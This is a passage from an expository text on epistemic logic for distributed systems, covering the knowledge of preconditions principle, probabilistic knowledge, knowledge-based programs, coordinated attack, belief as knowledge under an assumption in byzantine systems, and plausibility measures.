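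Even knowledge does not always accumulate. When someone shuffles a pack of cards whose order we know, we seem to lose knowledge. Moore replied that we still know the order before the shuffle and have only failed to learn the new one. This works if every fact is dated and the agent never forgets, but machines with finite memory generally do forget. Moore's practical reason, that changes of belief are hard to model, justifies starting with knowledge but does not help us model an agent that has already made a mistake.

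### If a condition must hold, the agent must know it

A bank requires its cash machines to pay only customers who have enough money in their accounts. Alice has plenty, but today the machine cannot reach the rest of the bank. The bank's rule concerns her balance, not what the machine knows, but the machine still has to refuse her because it would be in the same state if her account were empty.

Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, turned this observation into a theorem, the *knowledge of preconditions principle*. It uses two definitions. A fact φ is a *necessary condition* for an action if φ is true at every point of the system where the agent performs the action. An action is *conscious* if the agent's local state settles whether the agent performs it. The word implies no awareness, and a thermostat's actions could be conscious in this sense. The principle is:

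**If φ is a necessary condition for a conscious action, then the agent knows φ whenever it performs that action.**

The proof takes four steps.

1. Suppose the agent performs the action at some point without knowing φ.
2. By the definition of knowledge, there is a point of the system where the agent has the same local state and φ is false.
3. The local state settles whether the agent acts, so it performs the action at that point too.
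4. The agent then acts while φ is false, so φ is not a necessary condition for the action.

The proof does not depend on how the agents communicate or how sophisticated they are. Engineers have to satisfy the principle even if they have never heard of epistemic logic. For example, if the robot on the track may halt only inside its goal region, every correct program makes it halt only in states that guarantee it is there. Moses concludes that a designer must get the necessary information to the agent and make sure the agent detects that it has this information. Detecting this requires a sound algorithm of the kind that Halpern and colleagues described.

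It can be hard to see how much information is enough to act correctly. In one of Moses's examples, four agents stand in a line, each with a number, and agent 1 has to print the largest number and nothing else. Agent 1's number is 75, and agent 2 sends it a message with the number 100.

If agent 2 was only reporting its own number, agent 1 cannot print 100, because agent 3 might have 150. If instead the agents start from the far end of the line and each passes on the larger of its own number and the one it received, the same message is enough for agent 1 to print 100. If agent 1 thinks the line might have more than four agents, even learning all four numbers is not enough.

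An agent can also get the information from not receiving a message. Suppose that all the agents start at time 0, that a message takes one tick to cross each link, and that agents pass on a number only if it is larger than any they have sent before. Agent 1 receives "100" at time 1 and nothing afterwards. If it knows that the line has only three links, at time 3 it knows that 100 is the largest number, because a larger one would have reached it by then.

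The principle can also lead to new protocols, the rules each process follows. Moses describes work with Armando Castañeda and Yannai Gonczarowski on processes that have to agree on 0 or 1 even though some may fail. Roughly, a process may decide on 0 only if some process started with 0, so it has to know that one did. In their protocol, a process decides on 0 as soon as it knows this. A process that decides on 1 must then know that no process knows of a 0. No other protocol always decides at least as early as theirs and sometimes earlier, and theirs was the first with this property.

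A cash machine acts on what its memory contains, which may be false, so it can be said to act on belief. This is compatible with the principle. Suppose the machine pays whenever a stored value reads "in credit". If the bank's rule holds in every run, the value is never wrong when the machine pays, so the stored belief that triggers the payment amounts to knowledge that the customer is in credit. If the system is faulty, the principle implies that the machine sometimes pays without this knowledge, but it does not describe what the machine has got wrong.

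The theorem as stated does not apply to asynchronous systems, in which an agent's state may not determine when it gets to act. Moses notes that there are variants for these systems and for nondeterministic protocols.

### Requirements that allow some error

The principle fails when a condition only has to hold most of the time, which is a serious restriction because many real requirements are of that kind. In Moses's example, a judge in a legal system that jails only the guilty would have to know that the defendant committed the crime, but courts actually ask for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, suggest reading this as a demand for very strong belief and work out what such requirements imply.

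In their main example, Alice and Bob communicate over a line that loses each message with probability 0.1. If Alice gets a signal to go, the two should fire together, and whenever she fires, the probability that both do must be at least 0.95. Alice sends Bob two messages in the first round and fires in the third whatever happens. If Bob receives at least one message, he replies "Yes" and fires in the third round. Otherwise he replies "No" and does not fire.

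The probability that both of Alice's messages get lost is 0.01, so she and Bob fire together with probability 0.99, which meets the requirement. But Alice may receive Bob's "No" and still fire, even though she is certain that he will not fire.

| What Alice receives | Probability | Her degree of belief that Bob fires |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
| "No" | 0.009 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.100 | 0.99 |

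Her average degree of belief is 0.891 × 1 + 0.009 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.99, which is exactly the probability of success. Zamir and Moses prove that this is no accident:

**The agent's average degree of belief in φ when it acts equals the probability that φ is true when it acts.**

The proof takes the runs in which the agent acts, groups them by the agent's local state at that point, and applies the law of total probability. It assumes that, in any given local state, whether φ holds is independent of whether the agent acts. This assumption fails if, for example, the agent tosses a coin to choose between two actions and φ is "I am not doing the first". When the agent does the first action, its degree of belief in φ is one half, but φ is always false. The assumption holds automatically if the agent's local state determines what it does, or if φ depends only on what has happened so far.

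An agent's degree of belief when it acts has to reach the required probability only on average, and may fall short in nearly every run. Suppose a bit is 1 with probability 0.95, and an agent acts in every run but must meet the requirement that the bit be 1 with at least that probability when it acts. In 1 per cent of runs, in all of which the bit is 1, the agent gets a special message. In all other runs it gets an ordinary one, which leaves it with a degree of belief of 0.94/0.99, or about 0.9495, that the bit is 1. The agent meets the requirement because its belief averages 0.95, although it reaches that level in only 1 per cent of runs.

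However, the agent's degree of belief in φ cannot often be far below 1. If φ holds with probability at least 1 − ε² when the agent acts, then with probability at least 1 − ε its degree of belief is at least 1 − ε. Otherwise, a shortfall from 1 of more than ε would occur with probability greater than ε, and the average shortfall would exceed ε². For example, if φ holds with probability 0.99 when the agent acts, then its degree of belief is at least 0.9 on at least 90 per cent of the occasions when it acts. Zamir and Moses call this *probably approximately knowing*.

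The result is also useful in design. Any act performed with a low degree of belief lowers the average, so an agent can improve its success rate by not acting in such cases. If Alice does not fire when she receives "No", the probability that both fire, given that she does, rises from 0.99 to about 0.999.

The original principle is a special case of this result. In the finite systems that Zamir and Moses consider, every run has positive probability, so a degree of belief of 1 amounts to knowledge. If φ must hold whenever the agent acts, its average degree of belief in φ when it acts must be 1, so it must know φ every time it acts.

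These degrees of belief are still ascribed from outside, as the true chances given the agent's local state. The theorem does not cover an agent that is wrong about how often the line fails. It replaces certainty with probability, but still does not allow an agent to be convinced of something false.

### Programs that test for knowledge

If correct action requires knowledge, a designer might write the requirement into the program. A *knowledge-based program* does this with tests such as "if you know that x = 0, add 1 to y". The sender and receiver on the unreliable line provide the standard example, the *bit-transmission problem*. The sender's ordinary program is "if an acknowledgment has arrived, do nothing; otherwise send the bit". Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, compare this with a knowledge-based version:

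**If you know that the receiver knows the bit, do nothing; otherwise send the bit.**

This version states why the sender repeats the bit and leaves open how it learns that the bit has arrived. On the unreliable line, it can learn this only from an acknowledgment. Suppose instead that every message arrives after exactly five rounds. The ordinary program sends the bit ten times, because the acknowledgment takes another five rounds to come back. The knowledge-based program sends it only five times, because the sender then knows that the first copy has arrived.

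A computer cannot run such a program directly, because of the same circularity as with the two robots: what the sender knows depends on what it does, and the reverse. Fagin and colleagues, who developed these programs, therefore treat them as specifications for ordinary programs. To check whether an ordinary program *implements* a knowledge-based one, we proceed as follows:

1. Generate all the runs of the ordinary program.
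2. Use these runs to work out what each agent knows in each local state.
3. Evaluate the knowledge tests and see which actions they call for.
4. Compare these actions with those of the ordinary program. If they agree, it is an implementation.

On the unreliable line, the sender that waits for an acknowledgment passes the check, because the acknowledgment is its only way of knowing that the receiver has the bit.

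A small change can leave a program with no implementation. Suppose every message is sure to arrive, and the program is changed to avoid sending more copies while the first is on its way: "if you know that the receiver will eventually get the bit, do nothing; otherwise send it". If an ordinary program implements this and sends the bit at some point, the sender knows what its program does, so it knows that the bit will arrive and should not send it. If the ordinary program never sends the bit, the sender knows that the bit will never arrive, so it should send it. The changed program appeared in a draft of the textbook by Fagin and colleagues, who took several months to notice the problem.

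Other programs have more than one implementation. *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)* (Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus, 2023) gives an example with a single agent and a variable x that starts at 0. The agent cannot see x or tell whether it has already acted. If it knows that x is not 1, it may set x to 3. If it knows that x is not 3, it may set x to 1. We can test each set of values that x might take.

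| Values assumed possible | Knows x ≠ 1? | Knows x ≠ 3? | Values the program then produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | 0, 1, 3 |
| 0, 1 | no | yes | 0, 1 |
| 0, 3 | yes | no | 0, 3 |
| 0, 1, 3 | no | no | 0 |

Only the two middle rows are consistent. In one, the agent sets x to 1 because it knows that x is never 3, and x is never 3 because the agent only ever sets it to 1. In the other, the roles of 1 and 3 are reversed. The program does not determine which of these happens.

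A clock removes the circularity if the tests concern only the present. An agent's knowledge at time 5 then depends on what could have happened by time 5, which the program's earlier steps have already fixed. Knapp and colleagues trace this condition to Fagin and colleagues and note that it is sufficient but not necessary, since their version of bit transmission has no clock and still has only one interpretation. A clock does not remove the circularity for the sender that stops when it knows the bit will eventually arrive, because that test concerns the future.

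Halpern and Moses repair that program by having the sender stop if the receiver would get the bit even if the sender sent nothing more. Testing this condition requires a model that includes runs in which the sender departs from its program, and in that larger set of runs the sender no longer knows that it will follow the program. The repaired program therefore tests what the sender believes, with belief defined by ranking the runs by likelihood. If messages take five rounds, the sender now sends the bit once. These beliefs are true as long as everyone follows the program, so they behave like knowledge. But even Halpern and Moses, two of the strongest advocates of knowledge, needed belief to represent an agent that reasons about departing from its own program.

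Designers have several ways of finding implementations of knowledge-based programs. In *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (2010), the designer replaces each knowledge test with a guessed condition on the agent's own variables, and a model checker determines whether the two are equivalent. If they are not, the designer revises the guess. That paper applies the method to anonymous broadcast, and *Epistemic Model Checking of Atomic Commitment Protocols with Byzantine Failures* (2017) applies it to processes that must all commit to a transaction or all abandon it. *Knowledge-Based Synthesis of Distributed Systems Using Event Structures* (2009) instead extracts a knowledge-based program from a proof that the specification can be met, then looks for ordinary conditions that imply the knowledge tests. Its test case is sending a sequence of bits, and several published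 protocols for this task turn out to be instances of the same knowledge-based programs.

### Attacking together

Some tasks require agents to know about each other's knowledge. The best-known example is the *coordinated attack* problem. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose, so neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

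General A sends "Let's attack at dawn", and the message arrives. A cannot tell that it did, so A will not attack yet. If B sends an acknowledgment, B cannot tell whether that got through either. As with Ann and Bob's emails, each delivery adds one level of knowledge and leaves the next missing. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give a short proof that no number of messages is enough:

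1. If no message arrives, B does not know of the plan, so there can be no joint attack.
2. Suppose k messages are not enough but k + 1 are. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
3. The generals only ever attack together, so the other general must attack whether or not it arrived.
4. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

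*A computer scientist looks at game theory* explains that the generals cannot coordinate their attack because they would need common knowledge of it, which unreliable messages cannot give them.

Moses uses the knowledge of preconditions principle to show that any simultaneous action of this kind requires common knowledge. If A attacks only when B does, B's attack is a necessary condition for A's, so A must know that B is attacking. Likewise, if B attacks only when A does, B must know that A is attacking. B's knowledge is therefore necessary for B's attack, and so for A's, which means that A must know that B knows. The argument can be repeated without end, and common knowledge is exactly the resulting sequence of knowledge conditions.

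The path test shows that unreliable messages cannot produce common knowledge of an attack. After an exchange of ten messages, the sender of the tenth considers it possible that only nine arrived. If only nine had arrived, the sender of the ninth would consider it possible that only eight had, and so on down to none. If no message arrives there is no attack, so a path leads from the actual situation to one in which nobody attacks. A correct protocol therefore never lets the generals attack. *Common knowledge revisited* gives the more general result that nothing can become common knowledge in such a system unless it would also have become common knowledge without any communication.

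If the system can produce common knowledge, that knowledge also determines the earliest moment at which the agents can act. Moses considers agents that must all fire simultaneously after any of them receives a "go" signal. They cannot fire before the signal is common knowledge. Common knowledge arises for all of them at the same moment, so they can all fire then, and no correct protocol with the same pattern of messages could have them fire sooner.

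The impossibility result depends on the demand that no general ever attack alone. Generals who accept some risk of this can attack. In *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) work out how small this risk can be for processes that exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, R. An adversary chooses which messages get lost, but cannot see the processes' random choices. Each process starts with 1 if it is willing to attack and 0 if it is not. If any process starts with 0, none may attack. If all start with 1 and every message arrives, all must attack.

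George Varghese and Nancy Lynch published an algorithm in 1996 that has since been restated as a knowledge-based program. One process picks a random whole number k between 1 and R and includes it in its messages. A process is at level 1 if it knows that everyone is willing to attack, at level 2 if it knows that everyone knows this, and so on. After the last round, a process attacks if it knows k and has reached at least level k. The processes end up at most one level apart, so they disagree only if k equals the higher level, which has a probability of at most 1/R.

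Varghese and Lynch had shown that no algorithm can guarantee a risk below 1/(R + 1) in R rounds. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that the best possible guarantee is 1/R. Suppose everyone is willing to attack, and let ε be the highest acceptable probability of disagreement. A given process must attack with probability 0 if no messages arrive and with probability 1 if all arrive. The proof connects these two cases through a chain of intermediate ones. One of two processes can't distinguish neighbouring cases, so it must attack with the same probability in both. The other process's probability can differ from that by at most ε. Along the chain, the given process's probability rises from 0 to 1 in R steps of at most ε each, so ε is at least 1/R. With ten rounds, the generals must therefore accept a risk of at least one in ten, and they need twenty rounds to halve it.

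In their 1990 paper, Halpern and Moses argue that, strictly speaking, practical distributed systems cannot attain common knowledge, because they cannot guarantee perfectly simultaneous action. They define weaker versions, which systems can often attain, for actions that need only happen within a fixed time of each other or all happen eventually. They also argue that a designer can safely proceed as if something were common knowledge when it is not, provided the processors never encounter anything inconsistent with that assumption. The processors may then treat something false as common knowledge, whereas under S5 anything they know must be true.

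## Belief as knowledge under an assumption

Processors that treat something false as common knowledge are working under an assumption. The robot on the track is too, in a way. It can tell from a reading of 3 that it is in its goal region {2, 3, 4} only because its sensor never errs by more than one.

If the sensor occasionally glitches and can then show any whole number, the robot never knows that it is in the goal region. It starts at position 0, can stay there for any length of time, and can get any reading there, so it always considers it possible that it is still at 0. A clock and a memory of earlier readings would not help, because the robot could have stayed at 0 the whole time and all the readings could have been glitches.

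A robot with the program "halt when you know that you are in the goal region" will therefore never halt. Huang and van der Meyden point out that such a program is safe whatever the sensor is like, because what the robot knows is true. With the glitching sensor, it is safe only because the robot never halts. No other program can do better, because the knowledge of preconditions principle implies that if the robot ever halts, there is some run in which it halts outside the region. Still, if glitches are rare, halting at a reading of 3 is sensible, and we would like to say what the robot has at that point, if not knowledge.

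### Knowing what follows from an assumption

Shoham and Moses (1989), in *Belief as Defeasible Knowledge*, proposed an answer, which Moses and Shoham (1993) developed in a journal article of the same title. The robot does not know that it is in the region, but it does know that it is there if the sensor is not glitching. In the simplest version of the theory, belief is conditional knowledge of this kind:

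**An agent believes φ under the assumption α if and only if it knows that α implies φ. In symbols, Bφ is short for K(α → φ).**

For the robot, let α be "the current reading is within one of my true position". When the sensor reads 3, the robot may be anywhere, but if α is true, it is at 2, 3 or 4. It therefore knows that α implies that it is in the region, and so believes that it is there. If the reading is a glitch and the robot is at 7, it still has this belief, which is then false.

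A robot that halts when it believes it is in the region will halt at a reading of 3. The guarantee that it is in the region when it halts now depends on α being true.

The definition fails when the agent knows that α is false. Suppose the sensor reads −5. No position on the track is within one of −5, so the robot knows that the sensor is glitching. "α implies φ" is then true for every φ at every point the robot considers possible, so the robot believes every φ. It halts because it believes that it is in the region, but it also believes that it is not in the region.

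Moses and Shoham give two variants for this case. Aucher (2014) presents them alongside the simple version in *Principles of Knowledge, Belief and Conditional Belief*. All three versions agree as long as the agent considers α possible. The table assumes that knowledge obeys S5 and that α stays fixed.

| Definition of Bφ | What the robot believes at −5 | Belief axioms |
|---|---|---|
| K(α → φ) | everything | K, 4 and 5, but not D |
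| K(α → φ) ∧ (K¬α → Kφ) | only what it knows | K, D, 4 and 5 |
| K(α → φ) ∧ ¬K¬α | nothing | K, D and 4, but not 5 |

The belief arrows show which axioms hold. Under the simple definition, an agent's belief arrows lead from each world to the worlds in the same knowledge cell where α is true. If the cell has no such worlds, no arrows leave it or connect its worlds, and the consistency axiom, D, fails. Under the variant in the middle row, the arrows in that case lead to every world in the cell. Every world then has an outgoing arrow, and the result is KD45. Arrows cannot represent the variant in the last row, because an agent that believes nothing does not even believe logical truths. Negative introspection also fails under this variant, since at −5 the robot does not believe that it is in the region and does not believe that it lacks this belief. The truth axiom fails under all three definitions,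 because α may be false.

### What the definition buys

Philosophers have often tried to define knowledge as belief that is true and justified. Moses and Shoham instead define belief in terms of knowledge, as knowledge that the agent may have to give up. The advantages they list include short definitions and no need to extend the logic of knowledge, since the properties of belief follow from the definitions and the properties of knowledge. They add that belief is now based on objective facts about a system's states, as knowledge already is in computer science.

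The second advantage matters to anyone who already uses interpreted systems, because the runs, the local states and the arrows for knowledge stay the same. The designer only has to specify the points at which α is true. A model checker that can evaluate K(α → φ) can evaluate beliefs without change.

If we delete every run with a glitch from the robot's system, we get back the original robot, which knows at a reading of 3 that it is in the region. A designer can therefore build the same assumption into the choice of runs and speak of knowledge, or build it into α and speak of belief. Only the second model contains the situations in which the assumption is false.

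But this belief is closer to a working hypothesis than to a conviction. People who are convinced of something normally believe that they know it, which is expressed by an axiom Aucher discusses, Bφ → BKφ. The robot violates this axiom. At a reading of 3, it believes that it is in the region but does not know it, and by negative introspection it knows that it does not know.

Aucher also objects that if α is trivially true, K(α → φ) amounts to Kφ, so an agent that assumes nothing believes only what it knows. Aucher concludes that the definitions are untenable as accounts of conviction. Defenders can answer that they never meant belief to be free of assumptions. But then only α separates belief from knowledge, and the definition puts no limits on α. If we choose φ itself as α, then K(φ → φ) is always true and every agent believes φ. The theory explains an agent's beliefs only if there is some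 independent reason for choosing one α over another.

### Agents with false records of their own past

Research on fault-tolerant computing supplies such a reason. Computer scientists call a component *byzantine* if it may fail in any way, including by sending messages that its program forbids. Designers usually assume that at most f of the n components in a system will ever become faulty. In *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems*, Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues (2019) adapt interpreted systems to byzantine agents, whose behaviour and records may both be wrong.

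In their models, the environment keeps a true history of what happens, while each agent's local state lists only what the agent perceived. A fault can make an agent record a message that nobody sent, send a message without recording it, or do one thing and record another. The false entries look exactly like true ones. An agent can sometimes detect a fault by comparing its recorded actions with its program, but it cannot establish that it is working correctly.

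Knowledge still depends on local states, so it still obeys S5, but agents have very little of it. Suppose agent a's record contains an alarm from agent b. There is another run in which b sent nothing and a fault in a produced the same entry, so a does not know that b sent the alarm. In the extreme case, which philosophers call a brain in a vat, a fault has fabricated everything the agent seems to have perceived. Van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and Kuznets stress in *A New Hope* that this affects every agent, even in runs without faults, because the possibility of such a fault is enough to rule out knowledge. Fruzsa (2024) concludes in *Agents' Knowledge and Its Limits in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* that agents cannot achieve ordinary knowledge in most cases of interest.

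Agents in these systems still have to act, and they do so on the assumption that they are working. Write correctᵢ for "agent i has not malfunctioned so far". The definition of belief is then the simple one of Moses and Shoham, with correctᵢ as α:

**Bᵢφ = Kᵢ(correctᵢ → φ)**

If a is working, the alarm in its record really did arrive, so a believes that b sent it.

### What a message from an unreliable sender conveys

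Agent a's next problem is whether there was a fire. Suppose b's program is to send an alarm only if b believes that there was one. Even if the alarm arrived, b may be faulty and may have sent it for no reason. According to *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (2023), what a can infer is only that if b is correct, b believes that there was a fire. Kuznets and colleagues call this attitude of b's *hope*:

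**Hᵢφ = correctᵢ → Kᵢ(correctᵢ → φ)**

The name "hope" is a little misleading, since the operator has nothing to do with wishes. *Communication Modalities* describes belief as a precondition for action and hope as the content of messages.

A designer can turn hopes into beliefs by counting the hopes. For example, if at most one agent can be faulty and a has alarms from both b and c, then at least one of b and c is correct.

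1. If a is working, both alarms really arrived.
2. At least one of the senders is working, and that sender believed that there was a fire.
3. A working agent's beliefs are true, because it knows that they follow from its being correct, and it is correct. So there was a fire.
4. Agent a can go through these steps whether or not it is in fact working. It therefore knows that if it is correct, there was a fire, which is to say that it believes there was one.

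With up to f faulty agents, agent a needs alarms from f + 1 different senders. This works when the senders witnessed the event themselves. If news passes from agent to agent, one faulty agent can invent or alter it. Kuznets and colleagues prove that an agent can hope that an event occurred only if there is a chain of messages in which every agent was still correct when it sent its message. The receiver cannot tell which chains meet this condition, so it has to consider every combination of faults that fits its records, and the chains it can rely on may differ between combinations.

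A program can test for an agent's beliefs but not for its hopes. Consider an agent that cannot tell a world in which it is working from one in which it is faulty. In the faulty world, "correctᵢ" is false and anything follows from it, so by the definition the agent hopes everything, including contradictions. In the working world, it does not hope for a contradiction. Its hopes therefore differ between the two worlds even though its local state is the same, so it does not know what it hopes and cannot act on it. Its beliefs are the same in both worlds.

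The first axiom system for hope needed a special basic fact for each agent's correctness. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues remove these facts by defining a faulty agent as one that hopes for a contradiction. Hope then has the logic KB4, so its arrows are symmetric and transitive but need not be reflexive. Within each knowledge cell, the worlds where the agent is correct form a smaller cell, and the worlds where it is faulty have no hope arrows. *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (2024) notes that existing model checkers and theorem provers can handle KB4 because it is an ordinary modal logic. If no agent can be faulty, hope coincides with knowledge.

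Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also observe that their belief operator obeys K45 but not KD45. As with the robot at −5, an agent that has detected its own fault knows that correctᵢ is false, so by the simple definition it believes everything. This is harmless if the designer makes no demands on faulty agents, but it is a problem for an agent that is supposed to repair itself, which has to reason sensibly about its own fault. For example, if at most one agent can be faulty, an agent that discovers its own fault learns that all the others are working. With the variant definition, in which the agent falls back on what it knows, it could use this information without also believing the opposite.

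Recent work on coordination uses belief of this kind. *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* (2025) deals with agents that must reach a joint decision in the same round even though some of them may be faulty. Acting simultaneously requires common knowledge when there are no faults, but when there are, the knowledge-based program for the task tests for common belief among the nonfaulty agents.

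### Choosing the assumption

In all these cases the designer, not the agent, chooses α. "I am working correctly" is a natural choice for a byzantine system because the specification defines what counts as correct. For a sensor, several choices of α are possible, and they lead to different beliefs.

Suppose the robot halts at any reading from 3 to 5. If α is only the assumption that the current reading is within one of the true position, the robot does not believe it is in the region at a reading of 4. It might be at 5, because an earlier glitch could have carried it past the point where it should have halted. If α is the assumption that every reading so far has been within one, then at readings of 4 and 5 as well, the robot believes it is in the region, for the same reason that the original robot knew it was when it halted at the first reading of 3 or more.

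Neither choice works well over time. Suppose a robot remembers its readings and keeps track of where it is. If it reads 3 and then, one step later, 9, it knows that one of the readings was a glitch. The assumption that every reading has been good is then false for the rest of the run. The robot either believes everything or believes only what it knows, and later sensible readings cannot restore its beliefs. The assumption that the current reading is good has the opposite fault, because it lets the latest reading override all the earlier ones. After a hundred readings of 3 and one of 50, the robot believes that it is near 50.

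A designer can instead allow for a fixed number of errors. *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols* (Cignarale, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that each start with one secret, a single bit, and call one another to exchange all the secrets they have. At most one bit gets garbled across all the calls. After one call from b, agent a has a value for b's secret but does not know that it is right. Two matching reports directly from b are enough for knowledge, because both would have to be wrong for the value to be wrong. If the two reports differ, a third shows which is right, and agent a then discards the wrong value and refuses to accept it again. The agents thus correct their false beliefs without a central authority. Without errors, n ≥ 4 agents need only 2n − 4 calls to spread every secret to everyone, and the paper gives examples in which one possible error makes more calls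 necessary.

They allow only histories with at most one error, so they can call knowledge what Moses and Shoham would call belief under an assumption. This limit has to hold for as long as the agents keep calling. If the line garbles b's secret twice in the same way, a will settle on the wrong value and reject the right one when it arrives.

Faults that come and go raise a similar difficulty. *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* points out that the earlier logics of hope covered only agents that stay faulty once they have failed. Designers of systems with such agents use extra copies of components to prevent faulty ones from doing damage, and do not try to restore them. If an agent can recover, "I have never malfunctioned" is no longer the right assumption for it to act on.

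Ordinary measurement error is harder still, because it has no sharp boundary between good readings and glitches. In *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems* (2018), a robot starts between 2 and 12 units from a wall and measures the distance by sonar, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is about 2 units. If α is the assumption that the reading is within 1 unit of the truth, it is false more than 60 per cent of the time. If the limit is 4 units instead, α is true about 95 per cent of the time, but from a reading of 7 the robot can conclude only that the wall is between 3 and 11 units away, which is little more than it knew at the start. Wherever the designer sets the limit, the robot treats all distances within it alike, although those near the reading are much more likely.

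That robot therefore has degrees of belief, which it updates with each reading. A designer can also write *belief programs*, which replace "if you know" with conditions on the agent's own probabilities. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (2022) traces these programs to Belle and Levesque and gives the example of a robot looking for coffee. The designer can check, for instance, whether the robot has more than a 0.05 chance of becoming certain within two steps that it has reached the coffee. Degrees of belief represent ordinary error far better than a single α, but the designer must supply probabilities for the sensor and for the robot's starting position.

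The robot could also improve on a single assumption without using probabilities. It could start by assuming that none of its readings has been a glitch. When its readings refute this, it could assume that at most one has been, then at most two, and so on. After readings of 3, 9, 3 and 3, it would conclude that the 9 was a glitch and still believe that it is near 3. This series of assumptions amounts to ranking the worlds by how many glitches they contain.

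## Belief as what holds in the most plausible worlds

A robot that ranks worlds by how many glitches they contain has both knowledge and beliefs. The worlds its information leaves open determine what it knows. A *plausibility ordering* ranks those worlds from more to less expected, and the robot believes whatever holds in the most plausible ones.

If we drop the ranking and have the agent believe whatever is probable enough, its beliefs do not obey KD45.

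### Why high probability is not enough

The die example showed that "more likely than not" is too weak, because an agent could believe two things without believing their conjunction. Raising the threshold does not help. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket loses with probability 0.999. An agent that believes whatever has a probability of at least 0.99 therefore believes of each ticket that it will lose, even though the probability that they all lose is zero.

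A KD45 agent cannot believe of each lottery ticket that it loses and also believe that one ticket wins. If "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and the rest all hold at every world accessible to the agent, their conjunction holds there too, so the agent believes that no ticket wins. This contradicts its belief that one does. Any probability threshold for belief below 1 leads to the same contradiction if the lottery is large enough.

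With a threshold of exactly 1, an agent that believes two statements does also believe their conjunction, but it cannot correct a false belief. Agents usually update on new information E by replacing the probability of each event A with Pr(A ∩ E)/Pr(E). If the agent was certain that E was false, Pr(E) is zero and the formula is undefined. Statisticians usually avoid this by giving every event of interest a positive probability. But an agent that does so and believes only what has probability 1 will never believe anything that might turn out to be false.

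### Plausibility measures

Friedman and Halpern start from a more general notion in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I*. A *plausibility measure*, Pl, gives every set of worlds a value. The values need not be numbers, and some may not be comparable. The basic requirement is that a set is at least as plausible as any of its subsets. The set of all worlds has the highest value and the empty set the lowest.

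Probability is one such measure, and the *ranking function*, introduced by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, is another. A ranking function gives each world a degree of surprise, which is 0 for a normal world, a higher whole number for a more exceptional one and infinity for an impossible one. At least one world must have degree 0, and the degree of a set of worlds is the lowest degree among its members.

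Suppose that an agent believes φ if the worlds where φ is true are together more plausible than those where it is false. If Pl is a probability, this is the "more likely than not" rule. Friedman and Halpern identify the condition that a measure must satisfy for beliefs to combine:

**If A, B and C are sets of worlds that do not overlap, A ∪ B is more plausible than C, and A ∪ C is more plausible than B, then A is more plausible than B ∪ C.**

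Probability violates this condition even in a lottery with three tickets. Let A, B and C be the cases in which tickets 1, 2 and 3 win, each with probability one third. A ∪ B is more probable than C, and A ∪ C is likewise more probable than B, but A is less probable than B ∪ C. Ranking functions satisfy the condition. If A ∪ B is less surprising than C and A ∪ C is less surprising than B, the least surprising worlds among the three sets must all be in A, so A is less surprising than B ∪ C.

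Suppose an agent believes both φ and ψ. To see how the condition ensures that it also believes φ ∧ ψ, let A be the set of worlds where φ and ψ are both true, B the set where φ is true and ψ is false, and C the set where φ is false.

1. The agent believes φ, so A ∪ B is more plausible than C.
2. The agent believes ψ. All the worlds where ψ is true are in A ∪ C, and ψ is false throughout B, so A ∪ C is more plausible than B.
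3. By the condition, A is more plausible than B ∪ C, so the agent believes "φ and ψ".

In the lottery, an agent whose ranking function treats all the tickets alike gives each of the 1,000 possible outcomes degree 0. Ticket 1 wins in one of them, so the agent does not believe that ticket 1 will lose, although many people would say they believe this about their own ticket. KD45 itself rules out that belief for any agent that is sure one ticket will win and treats the tickets alike, because it requires the agent's beliefs to be consistent and lets the agent combine them.

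### Adding plausibility to knowledge

Friedman and Halpern keep S5 for knowledge and give each agent a plausibility measure at each world. They then define belief in terms of both:

**An agent believes φ if and only if it knows that φ is more plausible than not-φ.**

The word "knows" is there because an agent may be unsure what is plausible. In one of their examples, Alice visits an island where one tribe usually tells the truth and the other usually lies. Bob, an islander, tells her something, but she does not know his tribe. What he says is more plausible than its negation in some of the worlds she considers possible and less plausible in others, so she believes neither his statement nor its negation. If she had the same plausibility measure in all these worlds, the model could not represent her uncertainty about whether people like Bob usually tell the truth.

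How belief behaves depends on how the measures fit together with knowledge. Four conditions matter most.

| Condition | What it requires | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative measures | The condition on A, B and C above, and that two completely implausible sets have a completely implausible union | The agent believes the consequences of its beliefs (axiom K) |
| Consistency with knowledge | The measure covers only worlds the agent cannot rule out | The agent believes whatever it knows, and belief is introspective (axioms 4 and 5) |
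| Normality | Not everything is completely implausible | The agent never believes a contradiction (axiom D) |
| Knowing one's own plausibilities | The measure is the same at all the worlds the agent considers possible | The agent knows which things it finds plausible |

Friedman and Halpern prove that the theorems of KD45 are exactly the laws of belief in models that meet the first three conditions. The fourth, which Alice violates, is unnecessary because introspection about belief comes from introspection about knowledge. If an agent believes φ, then it knows that φ is more plausible than not-φ. By positive introspection it knows that it knows this, so it knows that it believes φ. Since it believes whatever it knows, it believes that it believes φ. If it does not believe φ, the same argument works with negative introspection.

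The truth axiom fails because the actual world need not be among the most plausible ones. The agent can have false beliefs even if we require that the actual world never be completely implausible.

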